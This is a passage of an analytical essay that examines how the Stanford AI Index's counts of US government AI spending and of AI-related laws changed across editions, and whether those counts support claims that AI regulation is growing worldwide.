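In the 2023 edition, Stanford HAI dropped the keyword figure for defense research and used only the Pentagon's. Requests rose from $1.1 billion for fiscal year 2023 to $1.8 billion for 2024. Ray Perrault, the index's co-director, told IEEE Spectrum that the government spending numbers "were hard to come by". The magazine added that the team had tried several approaches and got roughly similar results, whereas there had been an elevenfold gap a year earlier.

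The switch reversed the apparent order of defense and civilian research, which could have happened without any change in the government's priorities. In the 2022 chapter, the keyword figure for defense was about six times the nondefense budget. A year later, the government technology news site MeriTalk (2023) reported that nondefense spending on AI had exceeded the Defense Department's.

Changes in what agencies report can have a similar effect. According to GovWin's *AI R&D in the FY 2023 NITRD Budget Supplement*, the government's total request for computing research rose by $1.8 billion in fiscal year 2023, mainly because the Pentagon had begun to include its AI research in that total.

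Stanford HAI changed the contract measure more often. In 2023 it replaced Bloomberg Government with Govini, which uses machine learning to classify federal spending and includes grants in its totals. For the 2025 edition, the AI Index team built its own classifier.

| Edition | What it counted | Period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Contracts | Fiscal year 2021 | $1.79 billion |
| 2023 | Contracts, grants and other awards | Fiscal year 2021 | $2.70 billion |
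| 2024 | The same, with an adjusted method | Fiscal year 2021 | $2.59 billion |
| 2025 | Contracts and grants | 2013–23 | $25.0 billion |
| 2026 | Contracts and grants | 2013–24 | $20.4 billion |

The two classifiers give very different splits between contracts and grants for 2023. Govini found $1.68 billion in contracts and $1.58 billion in grants. The AI Index team found about half as much in contracts, $831 million, and almost three times as much in grants, $4.5 billion. Stanford HAI put all US AI contracts from 2013 to 2023 at $5.2 billion, the same amount that Bloomberg Government had found for the Pentagon alone from 2000 to 2021.

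The latest total, about $20.4 billion, is lower than the previous one even though it covers an extra year. Cumulative spending can't fall, so the team must have changed its data or method. Subtracting the old total from the new one therefore doesn't give spending in 2024.

Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026), the chapter's summary page, compares the $20.4 billion with $285.9 billion of private investment in the United States and calls public investment "modest". The government's contracts and grants were spread over 12 years, an average of $1.7 billion a year, while the private figure is for 2025 alone. The annual gap is therefore much wider than the comparison suggests.

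## What the law counts were used to argue, and whether they support it

The rise from 1 law in 2016 to 18 in 2021 was soon used to support the broader claim that governments around the world were regulating AI more. Stanford HAI's own press release introduced the figure with the words "AI regulation continues to expand", and The Living Library, a digest of governance news, reprinted the passage. *AI Progress Report*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, put the 55 laws and the 18 from 2021 under the line "Regulation is on the rise". The news site AIhub kept the index's heading about "global legislation", which is closer to what the team counted.

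Law firms also passed the figure on to clients. Morgan Lewis repeated it without questioning what the laws did. Burges Salmon's *Artificial intelligence increasing legislation in the US, UK and globally* quoted the figure but warned that laws mentioning AI may have little effect on how anyone uses or regulates it, so each law has to be checked against the companies or industries it affects. It also noted that some laws, such as the UK's Data Protection Act 2018, affect AI without naming it.

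Other publications also repeated numbers from later editions. Digital Watch's *Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence launches 2023 edition of AI Index* reported that 31 of 127 countries had passed 123 AI-related laws. Bertelsmann Foundation's *Which Countries are Regulating AI?* used the federal bill counts to show growing interest in AI policy in the United States. It named the National AI Initiative Act, the AI in Government Act and the AI Training Act as important laws. These mainly coordinate research, guide agencies' use of AI and train federal staff, so they are weak examples of regulating the industry.

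The statistics site Our World in Data republishes the country totals in *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2024* (2025), which gives the full keyword definition and repeats the index's caveat that a large act counts only once. It also notes that the 116 places covered include Hong Kong and Macao, which are not countries. The totals are cumulative, so they can't show whether a country has become more or less active.

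Stanford HAI also uses the law counts in its Global AI Vibrancy Tool, an interactive ranking of countries. The 2025 edition of the AI Index directed readers to the tool for the full country totals. Passing more AI-related laws improves a country's ranking, and a law banning an AI product would help as much as one funding AI research. The tool treats a high count as a sign of a thriving AI sector, whereas the news summaries took it as a sign of tighter regulation.

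The count supports the conclusion that AI regulation is growing worldwide only if three assumptions hold. Laws that mention AI must regulate it. The increase must reflect more lawmaking, rather than wider use of a fashionable term or a wider search. The countries searched must also be typical of the world.

### Do laws that name AI regulate it?

Stanford HAI's 2024 edition includes data that help answer this. Two people rated each AI-related law as having high, medium or low relevance to AI, and a third settled disagreements. A high-relevance law is fundamentally about AI. A medium-relevance law has significant AI provisions but a broader purpose, like the US defense authorization act for fiscal year 2022. A low-relevance law mentions AI only in passing, like a US spending act that encourages agencies to consider training workers in fields such as cybersecurity, energy and AI.

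The coders also labeled laws by approach, but only those of medium or high relevance. An expansive law builds up a country's AI capabilities, for example by creating a network of public supercomputers. A restrictive law limits the use of AI, for example with rules on facial recognition. A law could be both or neither.

| Year | High | Medium | Low | All laws | Expansive | Restrictive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
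| 2020 | 3 | 15 | 8 | 26 | 16 | 5 |
| 2021 | 3 | 17 | 10 | 30 | 12 | 6 |
| 2022 | 4 | 17 | 18 | 39 | 17 | 7 |
| 2023 | 2 | 18 | 8 | 28 | 13 | 8 |

The total for 2021 is 30 rather than 18 because the 2024 edition covered many more countries. Only 3 of the 30 laws were fundamentally about AI, and 10 mentioned it in passing. Twice as many laws promoted AI as restricted it. No more than a fifth of that year's laws restricted AI, unless some of the 10 that mentioned it in passing also did.

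A law can be rated highly relevant to AI without regulating AI companies. Stanford HAI's example of a high-relevance law is the AI Training Act of 2022, which provides training for the federal employees who buy goods and services. The coders sorted the medium- and high-relevance laws by subject. Of the 20 passed in 2021, six were mainly about economics and public finance and only one about civil rights. Economics and public finance was the largest subject over the whole period, with 31 of 99 laws, because legislatures often put AI provisions in budget acts.

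The coding gives some support to the claim that regulation is growing. The number of restrictive laws rose by one each year, from 5 in 2020 to 8 in 2023, which Stanford HAI described as a global trend toward regulating the use of AI. The trend is plausible but slight, and coding two or three laws differently would flatten it. It is also separate from the trend in the headline count, which fell by 11 in 2023 while the number of restrictive laws rose.

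### Did lawmaking grow, or use of the phrase?

Almost all of the rise in the total in 2022 and its fall in 2023 came from laws rated low-relevance, which barely deal with AI. The total rose by nine laws from 2021 to 2022, and eight of the nine were low-relevance. It then fell by 11 in 2023, when the number of low-relevance laws dropped by 10.

But passing mentions account for only part of the rise since 2016. The number of medium-relevance laws grew from 3 in 2017 to 15 in 2020 and then stayed between 15 and 18. Legislatures added substantial AI provisions to laws more often in 2020 than in 2017, though this growth had mostly stopped by the time the 2022 chapter came out. The number of high-relevance laws did not grow between 2020 and 2023.

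Another test of the count is whether each country's total stays the same when the team searches again. The 2023 edition doesn't print country totals for 2016–21, but subtracting its 2022 figures from its 2016–22 figures gives them. The table compares these totals with the original ones and with those for longer periods in the two latest editions.

| Country | 2016–21 (2022 edition) | 2016–21 (2023 edition) | 2016–24 (2025 edition) | 2016–25 (2026 edition) |
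|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 13 | 13 | 27 | 25 |
| Russia | 6 | 7 | 20 | 5 |
| United Kingdom | 5 | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Italy | 4 | 7 | 10 | 9 |
| South Korea | 4 | 5 | 13 | 17 |
| France | 4 | 4 | 9 | 10 |
| Japan | 3 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| China | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Germany | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

The first recount changed six of the nine totals. Belgium and Spain stayed at five each. The combined total for the 11 countries rose only from 52 laws to 58, but Italy moved from joint sixth place to joint second among them. The rankings in the 2022 chapter were therefore even less reliable than one would expect from the differences in search settings.

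Stanford HAI doesn't explain the individual changes. Some laws may have reached the databases late, which would raise the totals. The 2023 appendix also states that repealed laws are left out, a rule not stated in the 2022 appendix. This could explain why the UK's count fell by one. The rule also slightly exaggerates growth, because legislatures have had more time to repeal older laws than recent ones.

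The way the team dates amended laws also causes revisions. If a legislature adds AI to an existing law, the index counts that law in the year of the addition. The 2025 edition's examples of laws from 2024 therefore include France's Law No. 2021-1382, which parliament passed in October 2021. Stanford HAI explains that an amending law added AI to it in 2024.

The rule is sensible, since the original law did not mention AI. But it makes counting harder, because an amending act could count as one new law or once for each older law it changes. The French search in 2022 covered laws with later amendments merged in, so the team had to check each result for this. The original law is also another poor example of AI regulation, since it merged two French media regulators into one, Arcom, and the 2024 change lets Arcom use AI to detect online piracy.

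### From 25 countries to the G20

The index has changed its sample in every edition since 2022.

| Edition | Sample | Period | Laws | Countries with at least one law | Laws in final year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 25 countries | 2016–21 | 55 | 14 | 18 |
| 2023 | 127 countries | 2016–22 | 123 | 31 | 37 |
| 2024 | 128 countries | 2016–23 | 148 | 32 | 28 |
| 2025 | 114 countries | 2016–24 | 204 | 39 | 40 |
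| 2026 | G20 countries | 2016–25 | 96 | 14 | 11 |

The 2026 edition doesn't print a total for the whole period, so the 96 laws and 14 countries in that row come from adding up its country chart. The 2024 edition's text gives 148 laws, but the bars in its relevance chart add up to 152.

The original 25 countries were mostly rich, and the chapter gave no reason for choosing them. They did not include Portugal, which, according to the 2023 figures, had passed 11 AI-related laws by the end of 2021 and would have ranked second to the United States. Austria, also left out, had passed four, as many as France.

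The growth in AI laws was real in a group of active countries, but "worldwide" is too broad a description of it. In the larger samples, only about a quarter of countries had at least one AI-related law in the 2023 and 2024 editions, and about a third did in the 2025 edition. The United States, Portugal, Russia and Belgium accounted for 85 of the 204 laws in the 2025 edition, or 42%.

Some of the zeros may reflect missing data. In the 2023 and 2024 editions, Stanford HAI acknowledged that it could search some databases only by title and had found no accessible database for certain countries. It reduced the sample in 2025 because it could no longer access some of the databases. The samples also include territories such as Guam, Gibraltar and the Isle of Man, so "127 countries" is a loose description.

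Widening the sample can create a false trend when counts from different editions are compared, but not within one edition, where each chart uses the same list of places for every year. Someone who took 18 laws for 2021 from the 2022 edition and 37 for 2022 from the 2023 edition would conclude that lawmaking had doubled in a year. The 2024 edition, which uses one sample for both years, shows a rise from 30 to 39, or 30%.

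For the 2026 edition, Stanford HAI limited the count to the G20, a group of large economies, and changed its method to draw on Digital Policy Alert, a Swiss-based project that tracks changes in digital policy. Digital Policy Alert also tracks developments such as agency rules and investigations, but Stanford HAI counted only enacted laws. Stanford HAI warns that the new method may make the numbers differ from the previous edition's.

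The old and new totals differ a lot. Russia's fell from 20 to 5, although the new count covers an extra year, while Japan's rose from 4 to 10. The US total also fell, from 27 to 25. Stanford HAI describes Russia as having passed few "AI-specific" laws, so the new method probably excludes many laws that only mention AI. A stricter definition can't be the whole explanation, though, because it would not more than double Japan's total.

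The new sample also leaves out Portugal and Belgium, two of the four most active countries in the previous edition. It includes France, Germany and Italy but no separate total for the EU, so the AI Act still does not appear as a law.

The G20 figures show no laws in 2016 and 11 in 2025. The average from 2017 to 2025 was almost 11 a year, so the 2025 total is about average. If there were only three laws in 2017, as in the 2024 edition, at least one later year must have had more laws than 2025. The broader count had also leveled off, since the 40 laws of 2024 were fewer than the revised total for 2022.

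### What survives the recounts

The most reliable finding is that legislatures passed more laws mentioning AI in the early 2020s than in 2016. Every edition shows this, across samples ranging from the G20 to 128 countries and two different counting methods. The size of the increase is less reliable, especially when expressed as a multiple. The "18 times" figure depends on a single law from 2016, and if the team had found one more law that year, the increase would have been ninefold. In the 2026 edition, the starting count is zero, so no multiple can be calculated.

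Stanford HAI also made the count unusually easy to criticize. It published the search terms and databases in 2022, acknowledged in 2023 that large acts could make the totals too low, and added the relevance ratings in 2024. In its 2026 chapter, it warns that the number of laws does not measure their significance, and that one major law can matter more than dozens of narrow ones. Many people who repeated the 2022 figure left out the team's definition.

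The count is a reasonable measure of attention to AI, because a legislator who adds AI to a budget act or a health law has at least thought about it. The 2023 edition's heading, "Policymaker interest in AI is on the rise", fits the data much better than the claim about regulation in the 2022 press release.

Mentions in legislative proceedings are a more direct measure of attention, and they also rose in each edition. But these counts have also been revised. The total for 2023 was 2,175 in the 2024 edition and 1,557 in the next, which covered slightly fewer places and counted multiple mentions in the same session as one. Under the new method, mentions rose 21% from 2023 to 2024.

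Since the 2024 edition, Stanford HAI has also counted US regulations by searching the Federal Register, the government's official journal, for "artificial intelligence". The total rose from 1 in 2016 to 25 in 2023 and 58 in 2025. This count includes the agency rules that the law count misses, but it has a similar flaw, since it stayed near its record while federal policy moved toward deregulation. The Executive Office of the President issued 28 of the 58 regulations in 2025. Stanford HAI's examples include an executive order directing agencies to suspend or rescind rules, and an export control rule on advanced chips and AI models that the government withdrew in May 2025.

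### Similar counts in the dispute over state laws

Counts of AI bills later entered the U.S. debate over whether the federal government should override state AI laws. In July 2025, the Senate removed a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a spending bill. In December, an executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and tied some federal funding to states' willingness to avoid conflicting laws. The order's stated aim was to keep a patchwork of state rules from holding back innovation.

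Supporters of a federal override often cited the more than 1,000 AI bills that state legislators introduced in 2025. That number reflects how much legislators wanted to do about AI, but it greatly overstates what companies have to comply with, because only 12% of the year's bills became law by MultiState's count.

The number of enacted laws is a better guide, but it also combines laws with very different effects. Stanford HAI's count of 150 state laws in 2025 is based on a keyword search, so a law that limits regulation counts the same as one that imposes it. Montana's Right to Compute Act restricts the state's power to regulate the use of computing resources, including AI tools. Utah's law on mental health chatbots requires them to disclose that they are AI and bans the sale of users' health data. Texas passed a broad AI act only after removing most of the bill's duties on private companies.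 Stanford HAI also warns that its search probably finds only part of state AI policy, because a law must contain the exact search phrase to count.

Measuring a patchwork of state laws would require counting the duties that different states place on the same company and checking which of them conflict. Two states with incompatible rules could cause a company much more trouble than fifty states with identical disclosure rules, even though the identical rules would add 50 laws to the total.
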